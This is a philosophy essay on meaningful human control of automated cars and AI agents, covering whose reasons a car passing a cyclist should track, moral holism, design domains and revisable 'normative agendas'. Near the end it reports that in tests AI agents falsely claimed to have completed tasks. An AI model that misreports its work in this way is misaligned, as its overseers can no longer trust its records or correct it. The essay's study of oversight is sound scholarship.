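Additional facts can remove a conflict, so someone might object that a full description of the scenario would leave only one adequate set of norms. If the car's view ahead were only 100 m, all three sets would keep it behind the cyclist. The law matters too. One of the interviewed experts pointed out that drivers in the UK may cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. The cyclist in the example is travelling at about 11 mph. At 15 km/h, or about 9 mph, passing would be legal there, and a designer who chose *Follow* out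 of respect for the law would have to rewrite the norm "never cross a solid line".

*Follow* still forbids crossing and *Overtake* still requires it if we add that the passenger will be exactly five minutes late, that the passenger's colleagues will be annoyed, and that the cyclist does not mind having a car 12 m behind. Neither makes the decision depend on these facts.

Computer simulations test the objection better because the researchers know every position and speed. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar scene and compared four paths for the car: passing with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. They scored each path from 0 to 1 for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, then combined the scores using a weight for each person. With equal weights, passing with a small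 gap came first and staying behind came last. Staying behind came first when they gave the policymaker much more weight, and passing with a large gap came first when they favoured the cyclist. The road, the vehicles and the scoring formulas were the same each time, so a more detailed description of the scene could not have determined which path was best.

The formulas also involve choices. Suryana and colleagues average each score over the whole path, so a brief close pass lowers the cyclist's score only slightly, which may help explain why the small gap did so well. They also treat compliance with the markings as a matter of degree. A car 0.8 m into the oncoming lane scores e^(−0.16), or about 0.85, for compliance at that moment. They concede that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing, in which case the score would be 0.

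A related simulation shows how much can depend on a single number. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a car on the same road. The version with an ordinary controller stayed behind a cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The other version looked for a new path whenever the score of the policymaker, cyclist or driver fell below 0.7. The driver's score fell below that level after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the other lane and finished in 18 seconds. In this model, drivers start to lose patience after ten seconds of close following, which delays them by five seconds if the cyclist is moving at half the car's speed. If the limit were one minute, the driver's score would not have fallen at all during the 35 seconds. The researchers based their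 limits on studies of how drivers and cyclists behave. Such studies can show when drivers become impatient, but not whether their impatience justifies crossing a solid line.

If the objector added to the description that being late for a meeting never justifies crossing a solid line, only *Follow* would remain. But as with the aviary, the choice of design would then depend on the added premise, which a designer who prefers *Ask* would dispute.

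Designers can also look for a new design that avoids the conflict, a strategy Van de Poel calls innovation. The car might have chosen a road with a cycle lane, or advised the passenger to leave ten minutes earlier. Either would have been better for everyone, and designers have good reason to look for such solutions first. But a car that is already behind the cyclist still has to either stay in its lane or cross the lines.

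## Whose reasons count, and which of their reasons?

Anyone who applies the tracking condition, like the designers of *Follow*, *Overtake* and *Ask*, has to decide whose reasons the system should respond to. They also have to decide which of those reasons count, because people often want things they have no good reason to want.

### From the car's makers to everyone it affects

In one wording of the 2018 account, which Veluwenkamp (2022) adopts, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Read literally, this covers the manufacturer, the company that runs the car and perhaps the passenger who switched it on. The cyclist did not design or deploy the car, so counts only as a fact in the environment, like a parked van. The car would protect the cyclist only as much as its makers and passenger wanted it to. If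 they thought a gap of 0.7 m was enough, a car that squeezed past within its lane would meet the condition. The solid lines would matter only if the makers wanted to obey the law or avoid fines.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this short list by allowing a system to track the reasons of legislators and policymakers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add other road users and society as a whole, and think that even a company or a state could control a system. In their example, John is going home on autopilot late at night when he comes across an accident. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it and pushes the accelerator. The car disables the pedals and the steering wheel, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. It puts the victims' interest in rescue ahead of John's plan to get home, although the victims have no part in designing, deploying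 or regulating the car. The car responds to their interest through a legal duty to help, which expresses the reasons of the state.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that they are not necessarily recommending such a car. They write that "reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree" about which reasons a system should track.

If the policymaker's reasons count, the solid lines give the car a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and *Follow* becomes a serious candidate. If the reasons of society as a whole count too, the answer is less clear, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include informal traffic norms as well as formal ones. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed thought a car would seem "stupid" to human drivers if it stayed behind while the opposite lane was empty. If most drivers on this road cross the lines to pass cyclists, local habit gives the car a reason to pass,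 which conflicts with its legal reason to stay behind.

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s, includes still more people. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology or otherwise interact with it, from indirect stakeholders, whom it may affect even if they don't interact with it. Van de Poel expects designers to find out how a technology affects stakeholders and which values they consider relevant. The cyclist doesn't use the car but has to react to it, so one could argue for either label. People who live along the road and the colleagues waiting at the passenger's meeting are clearer examples of indirect stakeholders.

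Once the cyclist's own reasons count, a gap of 0.7 m is not acceptable merely because the car's makers think it is. But those reasons do not always favour *Follow*. Three of the 18 experts mentioned that cyclists may feel uncomfortable or stressed when a car follows them too closely without passing. In the simulation by Suryana and colleagues that compared two versions of a car, the cyclist's score drops when the car comes within 8 m, and drops further if it stays that close for more than five seconds. A *Follow* car stays 12 m behind, so in this model it would not bother the cyclist, though a real cyclist might feel differently after being followed for ten minutes.

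If the car never passes and five drivers queue behind it, each loses the same ten minutes as the passenger, an hour in total. If only designers and deployers count, 50 of these 60 minutes are irrelevant. If the other drivers count too, the case for *Overtake* is stronger, and *Ask* starts to look odd because it lets one passenger decide for six vehicles.

Being affected cannot be enough to give someone standing, that is, a claim to have the system respond to their reasons. The colleagues at the meeting are affected too, and few people would want a car to cross a solid line for their sake. Standing might also depend on how serious the effect is, or on whether the person has a legal right. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that a vague idea of relevance could lead to arbitrary and morally problematic design choices. Their scale of proximal and distal reasons shows who typically holds each kind,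 which helps designers list the candidates but not decide which of them have standing.

Researchers have differed in whose reasons they consider. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared two ways of sharing control between a driver and a partially automated car. Participants felt more in control when they had continuous access to the controls, but the ratings of control, safety and trust all came from the people driving. An interview study by Suryana and colleagues considers the widest range of people, attributing reasons to seven groups, including the general public and local communities. However, all 18 interviewees were experts, 12 from academia and 6 from industry. The researchers suggest involving other stakeholders, and their examples include regulators, insurers and urban planners but not cyclists.

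### Good reasons and the reasons that move people

Even if only one person counted, designers would still have to decide which of that person's reasons to track. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's influential account, a motivating reason is a belief and a desire that together lead someone to act. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. The two kinds of reason could also differ if she were right about the weather but mistaken about what it gave her reason to do.

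Now suppose the passenger's colleagues have postponed the meeting by half an hour, but the passenger has not read their message. The passenger still has a motivating reason to hurry. But staying behind the cyclist would no longer make the passenger late, so lateness is no longer a normative reason to pass. An *Ask* car would display its question, the passenger would say yes, and the car would cross the lines. A car that could read the passenger's calendar might stay behind. Designers who agree that only this passenger's plans matter can therefore still build cars that do opposite things.

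Veluwenkamp found that other writers on the subject usually meant motivating reasons, or something close to them. Simeon Calvert and colleagues treated any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour as a reason. Steven Umbrello wanted the climate control of a smart home to vary with its user's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp would replace "reasoning" with "reasons", because people sometimes reason badly.

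His argument for the normative reading starts from the theories of responsibility on which the tracking condition rests. Fischer and Ravizza, like others in this tradition, want to explain why a person who is hypnotized or addicted is not in control. A drug addict who takes a drug because he wants a high and believes the drug will produce it is acting for a motivating reason. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control. But he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as the prospect of a better life. The theories must therefore be about normative reasons, and an account of machines that relies on them for its plausibility has to be about normative reasons too.

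Veluwenkamp recognises that the argument depends on how the tracking condition is justified. Someone who justifies it differently could keep the motivating reading. Some philosophers also deny that normative reasons are independent of what people want. But many of them base these reasons on what a person would want under ideal conditions, so on their view a system that tracked the person's actual desires would still be tracking the wrong thing.

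The distinction is also independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be mistaken about an immediate steering decision or about a long-term career plan.

Keeping to normative reasons is harder in engineering than in philosophy. In their interview study, Suryana and colleagues follow Veluwenkamp in defining reasons as considerations that justify an action. Yet in their simulation the driver's score depends on impatience, which is a state of mind. The formula leaves out the driver's delay, a fact that might count in favour of passing. Only time spent within 12 m of the cyclist lowers the score, so a car that followed at 13 m for an hour would keep the maximum score, however late the driver was.

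The interviews suggest that the choice of reading would also affect what researchers record. Some of the experts distinguished what the car *would* do from what it *should* do. Personal motives, such as getting to work on time, often shaped the predictions, while collective concerns, such as shared road safety and the environment, had more influence on the recommendations.

### The gambler and the flower bed

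Kozlovski agrees that it often makes sense to track only normative reasons. If someone tells their car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, the car should refuse. But suppose a gambling addict asks his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. A car that responded only to normative reasons would apparently have to refuse, because the decision is terrible, and Kozlovski finds that refusal inappropriate.

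The example does show that designers cannot decide what a car should do just by judging how good the passenger's reasons are. A car that checked every trip against its passenger's real interests would be intolerable, even if it were always right.

It does not follow that the car should track motivating reasons. There can be good reason for the car to take the gambler to the casino even if he has no good reason to go. Adults are generally entitled to decide where they go, so his choice of the casino counts in favour of driving there, which makes it a normative reason. Nobody is entitled to destroy a neighbour's flowers, so the wish for revenge has no similar support. On this view, the strength of the gambler's desire is irrelevant.

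This reply saves the normative reading, but it requires designers to know which choices deserve respect. The casino case is harder than it first seems, because the money was meant for the child, whom the trip affects although the child doesn't use the car. If the child has standing, the casino case becomes more like the flower bed case. The reply also reopens the case of the postponed meeting. If the passenger is entitled to decide whether to pass, a "yes" deserves some respect even when it is based on a mistake.

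The gambler's addiction also matters, because Veluwenkamp used an addict to illustrate a lack of control. If the gambler cannot respond to his reasons for staying at home, having the car take him to the casino may respect his right to choose without giving him the kind of control that makes people responsible. The example is therefore better evidence about when a machine may overrule someone than about what meaningful human control is.

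Kozlovski discusses a practical way around the problem. Designers could write a "moral operational design domain", an explicit statement of the situations and moral limits within which a system is meant to act. It could specify that the car does not evaluate a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination, so the gambler would reach the casino. But whoever wrote this rule would also have decided, in effect, that the car should ignore the child's interest in the money.

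### If everyone has the reason, who is in control?

Veluwenkamp argues that designers who accept the normative reading face a further problem, which concerns the difference between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her only because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and I would have just as much reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it equally. An agent-relative reason against stealing is a reason for me not to steal, even if my theft would prevent several others, whereas an agent-neutral one is a reason to keep the number of thefts down, whoever commits them.

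Classical utilitarians, who think that people should produce as much happiness as possible, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues that this view is incompatible with meaningful human control as its supporters understand it:

1. An account of meaningful human control should enable people to find out who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this.
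3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this part.
4. Therefore, the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

He supports the first premise with the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, which is that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war. This raises the questions of whether anyone is responsible and whether we can know who. Suppose a weapon counted as under meaningful human control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. Minimizing casualties would be a good goal, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, knowing its goal would not help anyone find the person responsible.

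He supports the second premise by citing defenders of the account. Calvert and colleagues, for example, hold drivers fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it responds to the drivers' intentions.

The cyclist case illustrates the third premise. The danger of a head-on crash gives the passenger, the designer, the operating company and the policymaker a reason to want the car to stay in its lane. If the car stays in its lane because of this danger, it responds to a reason that all of them have, so its response does not show which of them is in control.

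Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow a system to have several controllers, but this does not put everyone who shares a reason to avoid a crash in control. A pedestrian on the pavement has the same reason to want to avoid a crash but no control over the car. The problem also arises for non-utilitarians, since many people who believe in some agent-relative reasons accept that many others are agent-neutral, and reasons of safety are among the most plausible examples of agent-neutral reasons.

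Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person because they are mental states, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility that made the account attractive. He prefers to give up the second premise. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

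Veluwenkamp's proposal also allows a person to have a claim to consideration without being in control of the car. If a car were instead under the control of the people whose reasons it tracks, then a car that leaves 1.5 m because the cyclist wants it to would be partly under the cyclist's control. The cyclist would then share responsibility for what the car does, which is absurd.

However, it does not give designers a list of relevant reasons. They would ask which facts count for and against passing, instead of whose reasons the car should track. Supporters of *Follow* and *Overtake* would also disagree about which facts count.

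### Reasons that come with a role

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to preserve the link between tracking and responsibility that Veluwenkamp would give up. They write about AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. In their main example, the head of a research group is the "principal", the person who delegates the work. She lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, and it drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests.

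Many of her reasons come from the positions she holds. She supervises students, belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules and has a contract with a funder. The rule that unpublished work stays confidential applies to her as a member of this institution, even if any reasonable person would share its ultimate justification. Likewise, the commitment to mentoring applies to her as the supervisor of these students. Baum and colleagues conclude that the reasons she gives the agent to track are agent-relative, because the agent gets them through her roles. They are also normative, since a role can give her an obligation whether or not she wants to meet it.

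They illustrate the neglect of such a reason with an agent that handles a supervisor's meeting requests. Over a week, the agent declines a number of meetings, each time with a good excuse: the slot is taken, the topic is minor or the person is unfamiliar. Most of the people it turns away are her students, because they tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal is wrong, but as their supervisor she would reject the pattern.

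The answer is attractive because it explains how a reason can be both a good one and *hers*. But the roles alone may not show who is in control. Suppose two group leaders at the same institution use identical agents, and one of the agents keeps a manuscript confidential. The rule it follows applies to both leaders, so to find out whose agent it is, one would have to ask which of them delegated the work to it. Tracking her role-based reasons may help to explain what she has to answer for, but the delegation seems to be much of what identifies her.

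One person's roles can also conflict. Baum and colleagues imagine that a student urgently needs the principal's time on the day the funder expects a piece of work. Both reasons are the principal's, and knowing this does not help her choose. She may also privately hold a stricter standard of confidentiality than her institution requires, and then has to decide which standard to give the agent. Baum and colleagues accept that the principal has to address such conflicts explicitly. Similarly, the passenger in the car has reason as an employee to arrive on time, which supports passing the cyclist, and reason as a road user to obey the markings, which supports *Follow*. The original disagreement then recurs within one person.

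The cyclist is a harder test because Baum and colleagues limit their answer to cases where a principal's roles supply the reasons. The research leader is clearly such a principal, but for a self-driving car the principal could be the passenger, the owner, the operating company or the manufacturer. The cyclist has legal rights as a road user but is certainly not the principal, having delegated nothing to the car. The cyclist's safety can still matter, because the principal, whoever it is, has duties towards other people on the road. For example, if the law requires drivers to leave cyclists 1.5 m of space, the car has a role-based reason to do so.

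But this protects the cyclist only as far as the principal's duties extend. A nervous beginner might want the car to wait for a wider stretch of road, and the principal may have no role that requires considering this. The students who want a meeting are better off, because the research leader's role includes a commitment to them. An account of responsibility may not need to cover the cyclist's wishes, since the cyclist is not responsible for the car. But designers who treated it as a complete answer to whose reasons count would leave out some of the people the car puts at most risk.

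### Why designers cannot simply ask

Van de Poel thinks that designers should find out what matters to cyclists, passengers and everyone else, but should not take the answers at face value. Some people think it is important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but that does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers should look for the values that people have reason to pursue. A survey mostly records what moves people, so the gap between its results and those values is much the same as the one Veluwenkamp found between motivating and normative reasons.

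Stated values can also rest on too little experience. A cyclist who has never had a car behind them for ten minutes may say that cars should always wait. Some people, including children and future generations, never get a chance to state their values, so designers should be open to values that no stakeholder has mentioned.

According to Van de Poel, it is not up to designers or their clients to define which moral values a design should pursue. One reason is that designers can be as mistaken as anyone else, and they are hardly neutral. A company that sells cars to passengers, for example, has a motive to conclude that punctuality is very important. Designers also lack some of the relevant facts. A cyclist may know that the drain covers on this road force people to swerve, which is a good reason for a wide gap even if no engineer has thought of it. As the gambler's case suggests, people are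 also entitled to make some choices for themselves, even when somebody else could choose better.

Van de Poel recommends scrutiny, which can take the form of joint moral deliberation. Designers may ask a cyclist why 1.5 m matters, and the cyclist may ask them why they thought 1 m was enough. He warns that bargaining is a poor substitute, because the parties are not equally visible or powerful. A car manufacturer, a motorists' association and a road authority might reach a compromise that satisfies all three, but cyclists would have to accept the gap it left them.

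## Why does a specification that fits one context fail in another?

Suppose a car manufacturer and the cyclists on one road deliberate and agree that cars should leave 1.5 m when they pass. They have settled whose reasons count and what to do about them, but only for that road. In a strong crosswind, cyclists swerve more, so 1.5 m protects them less than the parties intended. On a narrow village street, a car that must leave 1.5 m will wait behind a cyclist who has stopped and is waving it past.

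A specification can also fail when a technology moves to a new use. Drones began as military equipment, often flying over thinly populated land. They now also film events and perform in light shows, such as the 300 that flew in formation for the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. A military operator flying drones over a desert and the organiser of a display over a full stadium both value safety, but the organiser needs stricter rules about the distance between drones. Those rules lead to different requirements for the rotors and for the software that warns of nearby objects.

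Context can affect a specification in three ways:

- It changes which reasons are present. A drone that fails over a desert has nobody to fall on. Similarly, rain is a relevant reason for a car to adjust its speed but, as Kozlovski notes, not for a system that recommends careers.
- It changes what a reason counts for. That a drone is easy to see is a reason to use it in a light show and a reason not to use it for reconnaissance.
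- It changes which behaviour answers to a reason. If a drone's battery is failing, the aim of not hurting anyone favours landing at once over a desert, but over a stadium it favours flying clear of the crowd first.

Designers can often handle missing reasons by adding sensors, and contexts that call for different behaviour by adding conditions ("if there are people below, fly clear before landing"). Reasons that favour an action in one context and count against it in another are harder to handle, because the designer cannot give each one a fixed value and have the machine add them up.

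### Reasons that change sides

Holism is the view that reasons generally behave like this, and it lay behind Furlan's doubts about codifying morality. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If an object looks red to me, I normally have some reason to believe that it is red. But if I also believe that I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the object's red appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. Its appearance then gives me no reason at all to believe that it is red, not even one that is outweighed by a stronger reason.

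Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the point is to protest against a law that interferes in private life. An empty oncoming lane is normally a reason for the car behind the cyclist to pass, but it is a reason not to if the lane is empty because the police have just cleared it for an ambulance.

Holists have names for the ways circumstances affect a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates them with a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an "enabler", which lets the humour count without being a further reason. The remark's offensiveness may be a "defeater", which cancels the reason. An overly sombre mood may be an "intensifier", which makes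 the humour count for more.

If holism is true, a complete rulebook has to list the relevant facts, whether each one counts for or against an action, and everything that could enable, defeat or intensify each reason. These conditions may depend on further conditions. A designer who has written forty exceptions to "an empty lane favours passing" cannot tell from the list whether another is needed.

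Generalists, philosophers who think that morality rests on principles, reply that exceptions can be written into the rules. For example, one rule might be that a promise is a reason to do what one promised. If someone objects that a promise to do something immoral gives no such reason, the generalist adds "unless the act is immoral". If someone else mentions promises made under threat, the generalist adds "or the promise was made under duress". Eventually, perhaps, nobody can think of another exception.

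Dancy answers that this process has no obvious stopping point. He also thinks it changes the subject, because the absence of duress is not itself a reason to keep a promise, but only allows the promise to be one. The long rule therefore guarantees that it contains a reason somewhere, and he sees no need for such guarantees.

This second point matters to a designer when the rule turns out to be incomplete. If the rule is complete, a car that follows it behaves correctly whichever clause contains the reason. But suppose the rule says that cars must not enter a lane cleared for an ambulance, and the police clear the lane for a fire engine. Someone who knows only the rule has no guidance, but knowing why the exception is there would let them extend it to the fire engine.

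A better reply from generalists is that holism does not rule out a complete set of rules, because the reasons and the conditions that affect them could both be finite in number. Kant, for example, arguably held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. On this view the value of happiness depends on context, but a single clause covers all the exceptions. Some generalists add that people must have grasped a finite pattern in morality to cope with unfamiliar cases as well as they do. Their critics respond that even wise people may fail in utterly new circumstances.

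Holism does not prove that a complete rulebook is impossible. But designers must work with the rules people have actually written, and nobody has shown that any such list is complete. Dancy allows that we can still learn from earlier cases what to look out for. A feature that mattered on one road might well matter on the next, but designers should check whether it does.

### Drawing the limits in advance

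One way to cope is to keep a machine in surroundings that its designers understand, as carmakers already do. The "operational design domain" of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. The domain typically covers the road layout, other road users, obstacles, the weather, and how the car interacts with its driver and pedestrians.

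Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object that an operational design domain mainly describes what a system *can* do. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but that use is not morally acceptable. They therefore propose a moral operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought and ought not to do. For an automated car, it might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. For software that scores job applicants' video interviews, it might include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.

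To define such a domain, designers first model the setting where the system will work. They then use published cases, interviews and workshops to find out which moral reasons matter there. Finally, they need a way to keep the system inside the domain's limits. Geofencing keeps a vehicle within boundaries on a map, and flight envelope protection stops pilots from giving commands that would take an aircraft outside its operating limits.

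Moral limits are harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect these limits to remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and nobody can measure everything that matters. They conclude that humans, not the system, should decide whether and when it may cross them. If a situation might take a car outside its domain, the car can alert the driver or move to a fallback state, and the driver should be able to bring it back inside. This works only if the driver still has the time and skill to act, and a last-second warning does not leave enough time. People may also decide that nobody should use an AI system in a certain context.

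The proposal forces designers to say where they think their specification holds, which is better than leaving it unsaid. But setting those limits is itself a specification, and it leaves designers as much choice as any other. Suppose a drone must stay away from populated areas. If its designers define these by the number of residents per square kilometre, a stadium holding 70,000 spectators will count as unpopulated because nobody lives there. To protect spectators, they could defensibly either count the people present at the time or exclude every place where crowds ever gather. On a quiet morning, only the first of these limits would let a drone inspect the stadium roof.

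For the car behind the cyclist, the limits that designers set on the domain for overtaking can determine whether it overtakes. If they allow overtaking only on roads where the markings permit it, they have built *Follow*, but if they allow it wherever the oncoming lane is clear for 150 m, they have built *Overtake*. A cautious designer cannot avoid this choice by setting every limit as tightly as possible. A car that will not drive on roads without lane markings may avoid some accidents, but it does nothing for the independence of an older person who lives on such a road.

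What the car should do when it reaches the edge also depends on context. Stopping is a sensible fallback on a quiet street but a dangerous one on a railway crossing, so the designers have to specify fallbacks for different contexts.

### Keeping the specification open to revision

Baum and colleagues assume that people cannot list all their relevant reasons beforehand, and so expect to revise whatever they write. They propose that anyone who delegates work to an AI agent should first write a "normative agenda", an explicit statement of the conditions under which the agent may act. It has four kinds of content, shown here for the research leader whose "secretary agent" handles her correspondence:

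| Content | What it covers | What she might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Answer routine messages, and protect her time for research |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may decline meetings but may not accept speaking invitations |
| Considerations | Values, commitments and norms for cases that the rules do not settle | She has a duty to mentor her students; unpublished work is confidential |
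| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back to her | The stakes are high, or the situation is unfamiliar |

Much of this comes from her roles, so she does not have to invent it. Most entries are defaults, which hold unless something defeats them. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but that permission lapses if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator.

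Ordinary deductive logic cannot represent this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning "non-monotonic" when a new premise can remove a conclusion. John Horty uses a logic of this kind in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) to explain what reasons are and how they support conclusions, and applies it to Dancy's argument from holism. His approach shows that someone can reason systematically with rules that have exceptions.

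Defaults can also conflict. Richmond Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's later book of the same name, recounts the standard example. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both. Unless one default has priority, the logic gives two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A conflict with the same structure arises when an agent's agenda is to make time for students and to keep existing appointments, and a student needs the slot that a journalist has booked.

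A reasonable default can go wrong, as it does when the agent turns away the research leader's students. Suppose the agent declines any request made less than two days ahead if her calendar is full. In one busy week, students make ten requests, eight at short notice, while journalists and collaborators make ten, two at short notice. The agent declines eight requests from students and two from the others, although its rule makes no distinction between them.

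The rule suits journalists, who can often call another expert, but students may have only one supervisor. Short notice may be a good reason to decline a journalist's request, but in a student's request it may be a sign of trouble and so a reason to say yes. Baum and colleagues describe a similar problem with confidential work. The agent has a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, such as a colleague's question about the topic, but after half a dozen such messages the manuscript has circulated more widely than the research leader's confidentiality norm allows.

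Their remedy is a repeated cycle in which she writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and she then examines what it did over time and revises the agenda. This inspection can reveal commitments she held but had not written down, such as giving students priority, and cases in which the agent had to choose between considerations the agenda did not rank. It also gives other people, such as the students, a chance to object. Some of this can happen within a single session, and some only after months, when a pattern has become visible.

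Baum and colleagues call the cycle a spiral because each round should make the agenda more detailed, though they do not expect a final version. Their working assumption is that an agenda needs some general norms for the agent to follow, but that no set of norms will cover every case. If revisions across many deployments in one area of work settled on a stable set of norms, they would give up this assumption, at least for that area. Experience with such agents could therefore provide some evidence in the dispute between Dancy and the generalists.

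It is often unclear how to revise an agenda. Thomason asks how to tell evidence against a default from a mere exception to it, and doubts that anyone has a good answer. If the research leader finds that the agent turned away a student whose thesis was in crisis, she could add an exception for emergencies or stop applying the short-notice rule to students. The case supports either change, but with only the emergency exception, the agent would still turn away a student who asks an ordinary question at short notice.

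Inspection also depends on reliable records. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents falsely reported completing tasks, so reading an agent's own reports may not be enough. The researchers accept that current systems may not meet their conditions, and say that if so, people should postpone high-risk uses.

Learning from mistakes is also more acceptable in some contexts than in others. The research leader can apologise to her students and see them next week, but a carmaker cannot wait for a head-on crash before revising the conditions for overtaking. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulations first. This would help, but a simulation covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. The case for combining revision with firm limits set in advance is therefore strong where mistakes are irreversible.

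### Asking a person

Both proposals send some decisions back to a human, so designers no longer need to write an answer for every case. The person can look at the situation and consider facts that nobody listed. If they understand the decision and have time to make it, it is also clearer who is responsible.

But somebody has to specify in advance when the machine should ask, and that person can overlook the same things as the person who wrote the rules. The secretary agent might never have asked about the students, since each refusal was routine, the stakes were low and the rule was clear. An uncertainty threshold does not help when an agent confidently applies the wrong rule.

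Baum and colleagues therefore include triggers for gradual drift. The agent might alert the research leader whenever it declines more than half of a group's requests in a week. This rule would catch the eight refusals out of ten if she had listed students as a group. It could still miss refusals concentrated in a smaller group of students. If part-time students make two of the ten requests and the agent declines both, along with one of the other eight, it has declined only 30 per cent of the students' requests and sends no alert.

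A trigger that normally works can also fail when circumstances change. On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars occasionally asked for confirmation that they were making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

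This can happen suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people answer the requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 1,200 an hour. At 600 requests an hour, cars rarely wait long. At 1,500 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 every hour. After two hours, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Asking for help may be the safest thing for one car to do at a dark signal, but it can cause long delays when hundreds of cars do it at the same time.

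A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. It suggested that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each vehicle as independent. As with the secretary agent, individually reasonable actions had a bad result.

According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo responded with a software update for the whole fleet, which would let the cars cross such intersections "more decisively". The company revised its specification after seeing it fail, much as Baum and colleagues recommend. If the cars now ask less often, this should help in the next blackout, but asking may still be better at a single broken signal beside a busy school.

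### Does a full description of the context settle the matter?

In each of these failures, the designers had left out part of the context: the spectators, the students' habits or the number of cars sending help requests. But even a complete description of the context may not determine the right specification.

Adding details to the cyclist case did not settle the choice between *Follow* and *Overtake*, but a philosophical argument seems to show that a complete description would. Most philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If overtaking is right on one road and wrong on another, something else about the roads must differ. The complete set of non-moral facts therefore seems to determine what is right.

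However, this does not give designers a usable specification. A complete description of the road would include the position of every leaf, and would apply only to an identical situation. Both sides in the debate about principles generally agree that rules built from such descriptions are not moral principles, because they contain much irrelevant detail and do not explain why an act is right. To get a usable rule, somebody has to omit the leaves and keep the cyclist. That requires judging which facts are relevant, which is one of the things the description was supposed to settle.

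Supervenience also guarantees only that identical situations get the same verdict. That verdict could be that the car may either wait or pass, for instance if the situation is one of Kozlovski's cases of reasons underdetermination.

Baum and colleagues accept that two careful people acting in good faith could write different agendas for comparable work. Suppose two research leaders have the same number of students, the same funder and the same calendar. One reserves an hour a day for students and lets the agent decline their other requests, while the other lets students interrupt any appointment. No agent could follow both policies. One of the leaders may be wrong about what a supervisor owes students, but a more detailed description of the calendar would not show which one.

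## Can conflicting reasons be ranked so that one action comes out best?

A machine that faces conflicting reasons still has to act, so its designers would like a rule for ranking the reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose one that uses their scale of proximal and distal reasons.

### Ordering reasons by distance

The scale builds on John Michon's 1985 model of driving, which divides the driver's task into three levels: strategic planning (such as choosing a destination), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational control (such as steering and braking). The higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones. The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly distinguished intentions for the present moment from intentions that belong to larger plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combine the two ideas in one continuous scale and extend it beyond the individual driver, so that laws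 and a society's values lie further out than anyone's travel plans.

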